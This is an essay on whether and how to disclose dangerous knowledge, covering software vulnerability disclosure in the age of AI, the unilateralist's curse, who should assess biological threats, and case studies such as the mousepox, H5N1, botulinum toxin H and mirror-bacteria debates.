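Security researchers usually try to tell defenders about a flaw before attackers learn of it. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software), gives the vendor time to prepare a patch, and then publishes. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, says in *Principles of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* that the aim is for defenders to be able to act without attackers gaining more of an advantage. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* adds that users deserve to know about problems in the products they use and how the vendor handled them.

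Private notice gives the lowest loss in the software column of the table, on the assumption that the vendor acts. A vendor that knows the flaw will stay private may put off the repair, and then the expected loss stays at 0.5. A publication date gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. According to its *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the details at the end of that period if there is still no patch, and it shortens the period to seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If the vendor repairs the flaw in time, users normally get another 30 days to install the patch before the details come out.

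Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been testing an earlier announcement. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it names the vendor and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that many companies build other firms' components into their own products and may be slow to pass on a repair. The flaw stays on a user's device until the update is installed. The announcement gives those companies earlier warning, but it may also help an attacker choose which product to examine. The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier on Security, 2025).

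AI has made it less useful to report a flaw privately, because the researcher who finds it is now less likely to be the only one who knows about it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, told a vendor about a serious flaw and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He also used a language model to turn a published patch into a working attack in half an hour, which used to take experts days. Anand describes another case in which a researcher agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people who had found the same type of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. Three cases from one analyst don't show how often this happens, but maintainers of large projects have had similar experiences.

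In 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, began advising people to treat flaws they find with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same ones at once, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Linus Torvalds, who started the project, called such flaws "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. The developers still keep a private mailing list for urgent flaws that are easy to exploit and affect many users, and they ask people not to post attack code in public, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines*.

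Developers discussed the same problem that spring on an open-source security mailing list, under the title *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. One of them was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found through AI-assisted research, and to stop keeping such reports private. Coopersmith (2026) said that the Linux developers and the makers of several internet address servers seemed to agree. Holt (2026) objected that a flaw in a small project could be easy to find without anyone looking for it. He didn't expect 90 days' notice, but he wanted a few days to test a fix before releasing it.

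Both positions fit the calculation. If the chance that attackers find a flaw on their own rises from 0.5 to 0.95, private notice leaves an expected loss of 0.095 and immediate publication leaves 0.1, so keeping the flaw private gains almost nothing. For Holt's small project the chance may still be low, and a few days' notice could prevent most of the harm. The calculation also assumes that defenders can prevent nine-tenths of the loss. If attackers now need half an hour, while hospitals need weeks to install a patch, that share falls and neither policy works well. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, who calls for faster patching and investment in automated repair. This seems more useful than adjusting the disclosure period further.

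### Should only a few specialists know?

Müller reaches a more restrictive conclusion. He begins with information that it would always be wrong to use, such as a way to kill all life on Earth at once. If there is no other reason to spread it, he argues, then spreading it is wrong too. But he admits that hardly any real information is like this. Even knowledge of poisons could have had a good use if poisoning Hitler had been the only way to remove him. Doctors also have to know about poisons, and bomb-disposal technicians about bombs. Müller therefore wants a few specialists to know as much as possible about such techniques while somebody controls how they use them.

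Müller presents the question of whether to restrict dangerous knowledge as an old dispute between two physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller said that people should never prefer ignorance to knowledge, especially when the knowledge is terrible. Robert Oppenheimer, according to Müller, wanted to limit the spread of information about nuclear weapons as far as possible, even though nobody could make the world forget it. Müller sides with Oppenheimer but doesn't extend the argument to political opinions. He would let al-Qaeda run a website to defend its views, but not to publish instructions for making bombs.

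The argument is strongest where the defenders are few and known and the technique has hardly any other use. It works less well for software. Müller writes that if someone publishes a security flaw, hackers will use it. They often do, but vendors also repair published flaws, and he doesn't weigh the repairs against the attacks. He also says little about who would choose or supervise the specialists, although he accepts that the best computer security experts would also be the most dangerous hackers. A small group is easier to watch than the public, but each member knows enough to do serious harm.

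Restriction can also backfire, as the ban on *Spycatcher* did. Lewis and colleagues add two cases in which public concern about biological weapons led others to pursue them. When Western powers renounced these weapons in the Geneva agreements between the world wars, Japan took this as a sign that they were useful and began its own programme. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start one. They argue that late attempts at secrecy are especially risky because a public quarrel over whether to release a paper draws attention to it.

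They conclude that scientists should consider possible misuse before they do the work, when fewer people know about it and there is less to leak. They also want scientists to state how much a result would help attackers and defenders, and then to disclose it in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage. That might mean managed access, or not pointing out a possible misuse. But outsiders can't easily check restrictions that are made quietly, and a public record of each one, such as Navaie proposes, might show attackers what to look for. One compromise could be to let an independent reviewer see each decision and publish only the number of restrictions and the general reasons for them.

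When scientists are unsure how dangerous a result is, Lewis and colleagues usually recommend caution, because underestimating a danger tends to do more harm than overestimating it. A laboratory that applied this to every doubtful result could end up withholding almost everything. Lewis and colleagues accept that too much caution also does harm, and think it may have slowed the search for a treatment in one of their cases, which involved a newly reported toxin. They also advise that information clarifying the danger is very valuable, and this may be more useful guidance. A laboratory that is unsure about a result could first ask a few qualified people to assess the danger.

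### When any one holder can release it

Even if everyone agreed on when to publish, they could disagree about a particular case, and one of them might go ahead alone. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that eleven laboratories independently discover the same dangerous method, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. All of them want to do the right thing, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

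1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

The method becomes public in 69 per cent of such cases, although each laboratory judges correctly nine times out of ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive the general result from a model in which each person estimates the value of an action with some random error, and those who overestimate it most act. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that economists know a similar problem from auctions, where the winner may have paid too much.

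The same thing happens in reverse if everyone has a veto. If publication would be safe, but each of the eleven laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one will object in 69 per cent of cases.

| Who decides | Harmful method comes out | Safe method stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory can publish | 69% | almost never |
| One chosen laboratory decides for all | 10% | 10% |
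| A majority decides | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All must agree to publish | almost never | 69% |

The curse is therefore a reason to decide together and doesn't by itself favour secrecy. Giving the decision to a single authority removes the curse, but that authority can still make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides, which does surprisingly well in their model but offers no protection if that person has poor judgement. A majority vote does better because one person's extreme estimate can't decide the outcome.

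Organising a vote among the laboratories is harder because they may not know about each other, and telling everyone enough to vote could spread the information in dispute. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a holder who can't organise a vote could choose to act only if they think most of the other holders would agree. A holder could also require more evidence than usual before acting, and still more as the number of possible holders grows. National laws can stop individuals from acting alone, but the country with the most optimistic regulators may then permit what the others forbid.

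The outcome of a vote also depends on who can take part. If three laboratories could publish and two want to, a majority vote among them would allow publication, even if millions of people who would face the danger objected. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone affected a vote but leave the question open.

Another objection is that many acts people now admire began with someone who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues from this record that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the record doesn't clearly support them. They answer that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies discouraged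 independent action so strongly that the curse may have been a useful correction.

The objection seems weaker for dangerous methods than for whistleblowing. Ellsberg revealed what a government had done and what it believed, which helped the public judge its policy. Some readers of a method for causing an epidemic might use it. But the distinction isn't always clear. Bostrom and colleagues describe how *The Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s. Its staff believed that nuclear secrecy let a security elite make policy without public scrutiny. They could probably have made that argument without explaining how the bomb worked.

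The figures for majority voting, like the averaged guesses about the chemical leak, depend on people making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that in 5 per cent of cases all eleven rely on the same faulty report and wrongly judge publication to be safe, while each still errs 10 per cent of the time overall. The chance that at least one publishes falls to about 48 per cent, but the chance that a majority gets it wrong rises from 0.03 per cent to about 5 per cent. Such shared mistakes could easily happen on a committee whose members trained at the same agency and read the same intelligence.

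## Who is able to assess a threat: scientists, security agencies or outsiders?

A joint decision stops the most optimistic laboratory from deciding for everyone, but the people making it still have to judge the danger correctly. Assessing the risk of an attack takes several kinds of knowledge that one person seldom has. A virologist may know whether a technique would work on a dangerous human virus, and an intelligence officer may know whether any hostile group has that virus. Public health specialists can estimate how many people would fall ill.

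### Five ways to arrange the decision

*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) compares five arrangements for biological research that could help attackers. In all but the first, the government at least sets rules on physical security, such as how laboratories store dangerous samples and who may handle them.

| Arrangement | Who decides on experiments | Who decides on publication | Main advantage | Main weakness |
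|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's own choice | The researcher | The researcher and the journal editor | Full academic freedom | Nobody steps in if a scientist misjudges the danger |
| Institution | For universities, a local biosafety committee | For university research, the researcher and the editor | Colleagues check the work | Training is voluntary, and there are no licences or background checks |
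| Institution under stricter rules | The same committee | The same people | Licences, background checks and training become compulsory | The people who decide on publication still lack secret evidence and may want to publish |
| Independent authority | The committee, or the authority in hard cases | The committee, or the authority in hard cases | Scientists, ethicists and security experts judge together | It costs money and may drive scientists away from important subjects |
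| Government | Officials have the final say | Officials have the final say | The decision rests with those responsible for national security | Officials may overvalue security and extend their control |

Miller and Selgelid reject the first two because they give the public too little protection. They also reject full government control, because officials tend to put security above other values and a government that hides its own defensive research may lead people to suspect it is making weapons.

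They found no decisive reason to prefer either of the two remaining arrangements, and wanted more detailed designs of both. The independent authority is attractive because its members would include security experts with the highest feasible clearance. But a government decides who gets clearance and what each person may read, so the authority would probably be less independent than its name suggests. The authority might also forbid publication after scientists had finished the work. Researchers who risk spending three years on a project they can't publish may well choose another subject, even if vaccine makers need the research.

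### What scientists cannot see

The main argument for centralised assessment is that scientists can't judge the chance of misuse without intelligence they aren't allowed to see. Miller and Selgelid illustrate this with the Australian mousepox experiment. The result threatened people mainly because someone might apply the same technique to smallpox, which officially exists in only two secure laboratories. The danger of publishing therefore depended on whether anyone else had smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet weapons stocks, and the details are classified. Selgelid had made the same point in earlier work on the censorship of science. The editors who published the mousepox paper presumably lacked the evidence they most needed to judge the danger.

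The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much this can matter. Suppose an editor wants to know how likely a particular group is to misuse a paper about an animal virus.

| Question | Editor's estimate | After a secret report that a stock of the human virus is missing | After a virologist explains how hard the technique is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the group have the human virus? | 1% | 20% | 20% |
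| If so, could it carry out the technique? | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| If so, would it use the result? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of all three | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.04% |

The secret report raises the estimated danger twentyfold, although the biology hasn't changed. Better biosecurity training for scientists wouldn't solve this problem, because a course can't include the secret report.

Scientists who review their colleagues' work rarely find anything alarming. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collects the available figures. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the journals of the American Society for Microbiology, the editors gave three an extra security review. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having possible harmful uses, and rejected none of them for that reason. These numbers may be low because very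 few papers are dangerous, or because reviewers miss the dangerous ones. Several scientific bodies have complained that biologists know little about how others might misuse their work, and nobody has counted the dangerous papers that reviewers missed.

Germany's National Academy of Sciences and its main research funder proposed in 2014 that research institutions should handle dual-use research through their own ethics rules and committees. Salloch (2018) argues in *The dual use of research ethics committees* that this asks too much of a profession. Society lets doctors and scientists regulate themselves because they understand their own work and can discipline their own members. But they can't discipline a terrorist who reads a paper, and they have no expertise in judging what terrorists might do. German ethics committees typically contain doctors, a lawyer and an ethicist. They have no established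 link to the security agencies, which may be reluctant to show them secret files.

Salloch also sees a conflict of interest, because scientists gain from research that goes ahead. She would keep professional committees for advice and education but add legal oversight for the most dangerous research. The German Ethics Council, which advises the country's parliament and government, had similarly recommended a national commission that researchers would be legally required to consult.

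### What security agencies may not know

An agency could have the opposite weakness. If it knew about the missing virus but thought the technique was easy, it would overestimate the danger tenfold, as the last column of the table shows. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how intelligence agencies use science, argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American assessments of biological weapons paid too much attention to materials and published methods and neglected the practical skill that people acquire over years at the laboratory bench. The American Medical Association has claimed that physicians who do research are arguably best placed to assess how others might misapply it.

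An agency may also have reasons to exaggerate a threat. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, accept that governments should sometimes censor research, but warn that regulators have more incentive to block a paper than to allow it. People will blame them if they allow a paper and an attack follows, but hardly anyone will notice if they block one that would have led to a vaccine ten years later. Evans and colleagues therefore want regulators to be independent of politicians facing elections and of agencies with a stake in the outcome. They criticise the arrangement for the NSABB, the US advisory board on such research, because the agency that coordinates it also funds some of the most disputed experiments.

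Evans (2015) argues in *Dual-use decision making* that leaving these decisions to any single group is likely to skew them, because people overvalue whatever is close to them. A scientist, for example, may give too much weight to the pleasure of doing science. Evans also thinks assessors should look beyond the experiment to the people and institutions around it. An experiment on bird flu leads to protection only if companies can make enough vaccine and health services can deliver it, so its benefit depends on cooperation. Evans calls this a relational property.

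Security against attack is positional, meaning that one side is safe partly because the other side lacks something. Secrecy about a weapons programme, for example, helps its owners at their rivals' expense. An agency that works daily to keep things from enemies will probably understand this well. It may be less likely to ask whether a vaccine promised by researchers would ever reach a clinic, although that affects how much anyone loses if the research stops.

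### May scientists leave the judgement to others?

If nobody has all the knowledge, perhaps scientists should do the science and leave misuse to a specialist agency. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, takes this idea seriously. A defence lawyer may fight for a client without weighing the other side's interests, because the court as a whole is supposed to produce a just result. Scientists might likewise pursue knowledge while an agency assesses how others will use it. The agency would employ people with the right mix of skills. It would also avoid duplicated effort, because it could judge a whole type of research at once instead of each laboratory starting from scratch.

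Douglas objects that the arrangement excuses scientists only if the agency does its share, and in 2014 no official body assessed the misuse of most research. Ethics committees looked mainly at how scientists treated the people in their studies, and most funders did not consider misuse. Scientists were like a lawyer in a country without functioning courts, who could hardly rely on the courts to correct an injustice.

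His other objection, which would apply even if the agency worked well, is that in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe, a quick check by the scientist takes very little effort and might prevent a disaster. Douglas concludes that scientists may leave most assessments to others but should still make at least a cursory one in severe cases. Those are the cases that people argue about, so his concession relieves scientists of less responsibility than it first appears to.

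This seems right, and the mousepox example supports it. An agency can't assess a result unless somebody brings it to them. The researchers couldn't know who had smallpox, but they could recognise that the question mattered and ask somebody who might know.

### What a central assessor does

Suppose the police learn of a theft from a laboratory, a supplier reports an odd order for equipment, and a foreign intelligence service hears an extremist boast about a coming attack. Each report means little alone, so a central assessor combines them and asks whether the same people are involved, what they intend and whether they have the skill to do it. It then ranks the threat against others competing for the same money and police officers, and decides whom to warn.

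Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre has assessed terrorist threats since 2003, with staff from the police, the intelligence agencies and several government departments. The public sees one of five threat levels, from low to critical, while officials who plan the response receive much more information.

The hardest decision is often whether to issue a warning. Hospitals could prepare for a particular poison if they knew about it, but a message to every hospital would probably reach the attackers and might expose an informer. Centralisation also makes an assessor's mistakes more harmful, because the police, hospitals and ministers all rely on the same judgement.

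### How well have agencies assessed biological threats?

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian. According to Evans, it included civilian and military laboratories and involved the Soviet intelligence services. A laboratory that develops weapons can look much like one that develops vaccines, especially from a satellite. Western agencies suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty but did not grasp the size of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

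Outside scientists did not do better. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people. American officials suspected an accident at a military site, while Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible and defended it for years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site, and his team published this evidence in 1994. The agencies had been right about the accident, but it took open scientific work to confirm it.

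US intelligence agencies reported a weapons programme in Iraq that did not exist. In October 2002 an official intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons, and Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim at the United Nations before the invasion in 2003. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the claim had rested almost entirely on one Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball. He had spoken to German intelligence, and the US Defense Department had circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. CIA officers did not question him until 2004, and they concluded that he had made his story up.

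The number of reports may have made the evidence seem stronger than it was. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 per cent chance that the factories exist, and believes a report like this is four times as likely if they exist as if they don't. One report raises the chance to about 31 per cent. Three independent reports would raise it to about 88 per cent, but three reports from the same man would leave it close to 31 per cent.

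After the invasion of Iraq, American forces found two suspicious trailers. In May 2003, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency publicly described them as mobile weapons plants, although technical experts sent by the Pentagon had just reported that they were not. The official survey of Iraq's weapons later judged that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen, which the Iraqi army used for weather balloons.

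An assessment can also fail because of its method. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used a computer model to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them, and intended the ranking to guide spending on defences. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the model in 2008 and advised the department not to base decisions on it until its flaws were corrected. The model gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities, so it ignored how attackers react to defences. It was also more complicated than the evidence justified. Outside experts in risk analysis could find these faults by examining the method, without knowing about any particular terrorist group.

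These cases don't show how often agencies are right, because failures eventually become public, often through an inquiry, while an attack that an agency quietly prevented may stay secret for decades. But even with access to secrets, the agencies missed a huge programme and reported a small one that did not exist.

### Do analysts with secrets forecast better than outsiders?

Forecasting studies offer a fairer test because they count successes as well as failures. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and if anything were underconfident.

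Outsiders forecast about as well as US intelligence analysts when both groups used prediction markets, in which people bet on whether an event will happen and the price serves as its probability. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the available studies, rejects the popular claim that superforecasters, ordinary people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, beat analysts by 30 per cent without seeing any secrets. That figure compares the best method of combining outsiders' forecasts with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. Much of the advantage therefore seems to have come from better ways of combining forecasts.

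Performing equally well without access to secrets is still impressive. But most of the questions in these contests concerned public events, such as elections and treaties, whose outcomes would be known within months, so we can learn little from the results about whether an outsider could have discovered Biopreparat.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that a prediction market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports on the same events. They used 99 forecasts from 41 reports. Because the reports used words rather than numbers, experienced analysts who had not taken part in the market estimated the probability each passage implied.

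*Too soon to tell*, a reply by Mandel, questions that conclusion. The analysts who translated the reports' words into numbers also made their own forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. So pooling many people's judgments may not explain the market's result, and the translation may have made the reports look less accurate than they were. The market also ran on a classified network that only government staff could use, so the study can't show whether access to secret information improves forecasts.

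Comparisons of generalists with subject experts are also inconclusive. According to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, surprisingly few studies make this comparison, and in the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally.

Subject experts and superforecasters can disagree widely about rare disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament of 170 people, half from each group. The groups made their forecasts separately and then debated them together. One question was how likely an engineered disease was to kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. The experts' median answer was 3 per cent and the superforecasters' was 0.8 per cent, and nobody can yet say which was closer.

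### An open assessment of AI and biology

The Forecasting Research Institute openly assessed a more recent danger in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose, and how their answers would change if large language models became better at biology.

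The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The experts expected the risk to fall back to about 0.4 per cent with compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models.

The panel was badly wrong about how soon this would happen. Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had apparently done so by April 2025, before the institute published the study.

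This doesn't mean the true risk had already risen to 1.5 per cent. The experts gave that figure assuming the test was very hard. Once a model had passed it years early, they might reasonably have decided that passing was weaker evidence of danger than they had thought.

Later evidence gives some support to that view. Another organisation, Active Site, ran a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 language models help people with practical laboratory work. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the outcome better than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. They also thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak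 would become about twice as likely. An attacker has to do more than laboratory work, so a tool can help people a great deal in the laboratory without raising the overall risk by the same factor.

Nobody will be able to check the central estimates for a long time. If the yearly risk is 0.3 per cent, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97 per cent. At 1.5 per cent it is 86 per cent, so ten years without one would hardly help anyone choose between the two estimates. Forecasters can check their judgement on questions that will be settled sooner, such as when a model will pass a test. In this case they could find the mistake because the institute had published the forecast and the test had a measurable result.

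### What access to secrets adds

Secret information is most useful for assessing a threat when the answer depends on something that people are hiding. Pasechnik knew what was happening inside Biopreparat, and no panel of outsiders could have learned this by averaging its guesses. For the same reason, a biologist who wants to know whether a terrorist group has smallpox has little choice but to ask an intelligence agency.

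Secret files add much less to questions that people can answer from public evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel misjudged the pace of AI, but it probably didn't need secret files to do better, because AI companies and independent testers were constantly publishing results. Secret files also can't fix a poor risk model or supply a virologist's experience.

Secrecy also helped the claim about Iraq's mobile factories go unchallenged. German intelligence officers doubted Curveball, but most people who heard Powell's speech had no way to know this. Openness does not guarantee a correct assessment either. Meselson's mistake about Sverdlovsk survived for years in public debate, and he could correct it only after he had access to the city.

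One practical answer is to divide the assessment by expertise. In the smallpox example, an agency could estimate whether a group has the virus and intends to use it, while virologists estimate how hard the technique is and public health specialists estimate the damage. The agency could give the others a probability without naming its sources. This would fit either arrangement that Miller and Selgelid did not rule out, since they note that the government could also advise a university's own committee.

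The other specialists would still have to decide how far to trust the agency's number. It might come from a reliable witness like Pasechnik or an unreliable one like Curveball, and they couldn't tell which unless someone independent had examined the source.

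## What happened when biological findings were published or held back?

Biologists have had to decide whether to publish or withhold real findings, usually before anyone had settled who should decide. The mousepox researchers published their result in full. Ten years later a US government board opposed full publication of two papers on bird flu, then reversed its position. In 2013 a team in California withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin. In 2024 a group of scientists warned about an organism that nobody could yet make.

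### Mousepox, 2001

While looking for a way to control wild mice, the Australian team genetically altered the mousepox virus and found that it now killed vaccinated mice too. This raised concerns about smallpox, a related virus that killed about 30 per cent of the people it infected.

At first only the researchers and their institutions held the result. It isn't clear how carefully anyone weighed the danger before the paper appeared in a scientific journal. Lewis and colleagues say the Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. But Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) write in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that the paper came out without any prior evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true if officials had a view but nobody formally reviewed the risks.

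Some critics said the paper could only endanger people. Other scientists at the same institution complained that the team should never have done the experiment because its outcome was predictable. These criticisms are hard to reconcile, since a predictable result would have told skilled attackers very little.

Supporters thought the paper had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone might not be enough, and it prompted work on drugs against smallpox. US regulators approved the first such drug in 2018. The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 would probably have led governments to pay for one anyway, so the drug was only partly due to the paper.

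No attack using the method has come to light in 25 years. That is weak evidence that publication was safe, because an attacker would also have needed smallpox. A better argument for publishing is that it warns other researchers who might produce the same result by accident. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of other researchers who got a surprising and possibly dangerous result, threw out their stocks of the virus and never published. If the stories are true, those researchers kept the result from attackers but also failed to warn colleagues who might repeat it.

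### Bird flu, 2011 to 2012

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar conclusion through a different experiment. H5N1 rarely passes from one person to another, but it often kills people who catch it from birds. Lewis and colleagues cite a World Health Organization (WHO) count of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003, a fatality rate of 53 per cent. The true rate is probably lower because mild cases often go unrecorded, but the 1918 flu killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of about 2.5 per cent.

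The two teams had sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*, so editors and reviewers also had the details. The US government, which had funded the work, asked the NSABB for advice. The board had no power to stop the journals from publishing, but in December 2011 it recommended that they publish the main conclusions and leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. It wanted public health officials and other scientists with a good reason to receive the full papers, but there was no system for choosing them.

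In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work, and the pause lasted about a year. A WHO meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the NSABB met again, read revised versions of the papers and received a classified briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help someone planning harm, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in wild bird flu, though not together in one strain.

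The Dutch government then told Fouchier he needed an export licence to send the revised paper to *Science* in the United States. European rules on dual-use exports cover know-how about certain pathogens but exempt basic research, and Fouchier argued that his work was exempt. He applied under protest and got the licence in April. Both papers were published by the end of June. His employer challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeal court set that judgment aside on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a virologist needs a licence to publish.

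The two governments were trying to control information that had already spread. Fouchier had described the work at a conference, and co-authors, reviewers and editors had read the manuscripts. The public dispute also drew attention to the experiments. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy tend to have this effect.

It is hard to say whether the board corrected a mistake in March or gave in to pressure. The papers had changed and its members had heard new evidence. But Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Smith and Kamradt-Scott cite his letter as a sign that even a board with mixed expertise is open to accusations of conflicts of interest. They call the review a partial success because someone at least weighed the risks before publication, but they doubt that it changed the outcome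 much.

### Botulinum toxin H, 2013

Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, which have to match the type of toxin. Scientists knew of seven types, A to G. In 2013 a team at California's public health department reported an eighth, which they called H, from an infant with botulism. They said in two papers that its gene sequence differed substantially from the others and that no existing antitoxin neutralised it.

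The team had both the bacterium and the sequence. They asked their journal for permission to publish without putting the sequence in a public database, because it might help an attacker acquire the toxin. The journal agreed because no antitoxin existed yet. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) reports that the editors and the team also consulted branches of the US government.

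As a result, few laboratories could start work on an antitoxin or check whether one was needed. When other laboratories eventually received the bacterium, they found that the sequence was less unusual than the team had reported and that an existing antitoxin worked. They published these findings about two years after the first announcement.

In this case the restriction damaged the risk assessment. The journal allowed the secrecy because no antitoxin was thought to work, but the secrecy made that claim hard to test. Anyone who relied on the first papers would have assumed that little could be done for a victim, even though hospitals already had a treatment.

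Paul Keim, a microbiologist who had led the NSABB during the bird flu dispute, wrote in a commentary on the later tests that scientists also have a duty to let others develop countermeasures. He added that it is unethical to hold back competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons. Outsiders can't easily tell such motives from concern about safety, because a team that withholds a dangerous sequence also keeps the follow-up research to itself.

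Lewis and colleagues think the worst plausible result of publishing the sequence was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe, because even state programmes struggled to spread toxins over large areas. They therefore lean towards at least limited disclosure. The team could have kept the sequence out of public databases and still promptly sent the bacterium to two or three well-equipped laboratories, which would probably have found the error.

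### Mirror bacteria, since 2024

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth almost always uses just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be a living cell built from the opposite forms, but nobody has made one. Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some laboratories had named a complete mirror cell as a goal.

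In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence showed that they would be safe. They also published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had hoped to make mirror organisms themselves but changed their minds because of their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

They reasoned that immune systems might not detect a mirror bacterium, because they recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and microscopic predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. If such a bacterium escaped and found enough food, it could spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it.

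The people who decided to publish were among those best placed to build the organism. They had no finished method to withhold, and they estimated that no one would be able to build it for at least a decade. They disclosed that the danger existed, how large it might be and much of the biology behind it.

The main scientific objection is that nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of this is inference. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. According to the Russian-language kz24.news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help it hide from the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Restrictions might also hinder useful chemistry. Supporters of a ban want to exempt work on mirror molecules, but some of those molecules could also be building blocks for a mirror cell,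 so the boundary won't always be obvious.

A public warning about a danger may also give someone the idea of creating it. In July 2026 RAND published a strategy for preventing mirror life, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises. RAND accepts that some people might pursue mirror life because they think they could control it as a weapon, but it still calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing", since the materials and skills are available around the world. It wants the United States to engage China and other scientific powers before anyone creates a mirror organism, because defence could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

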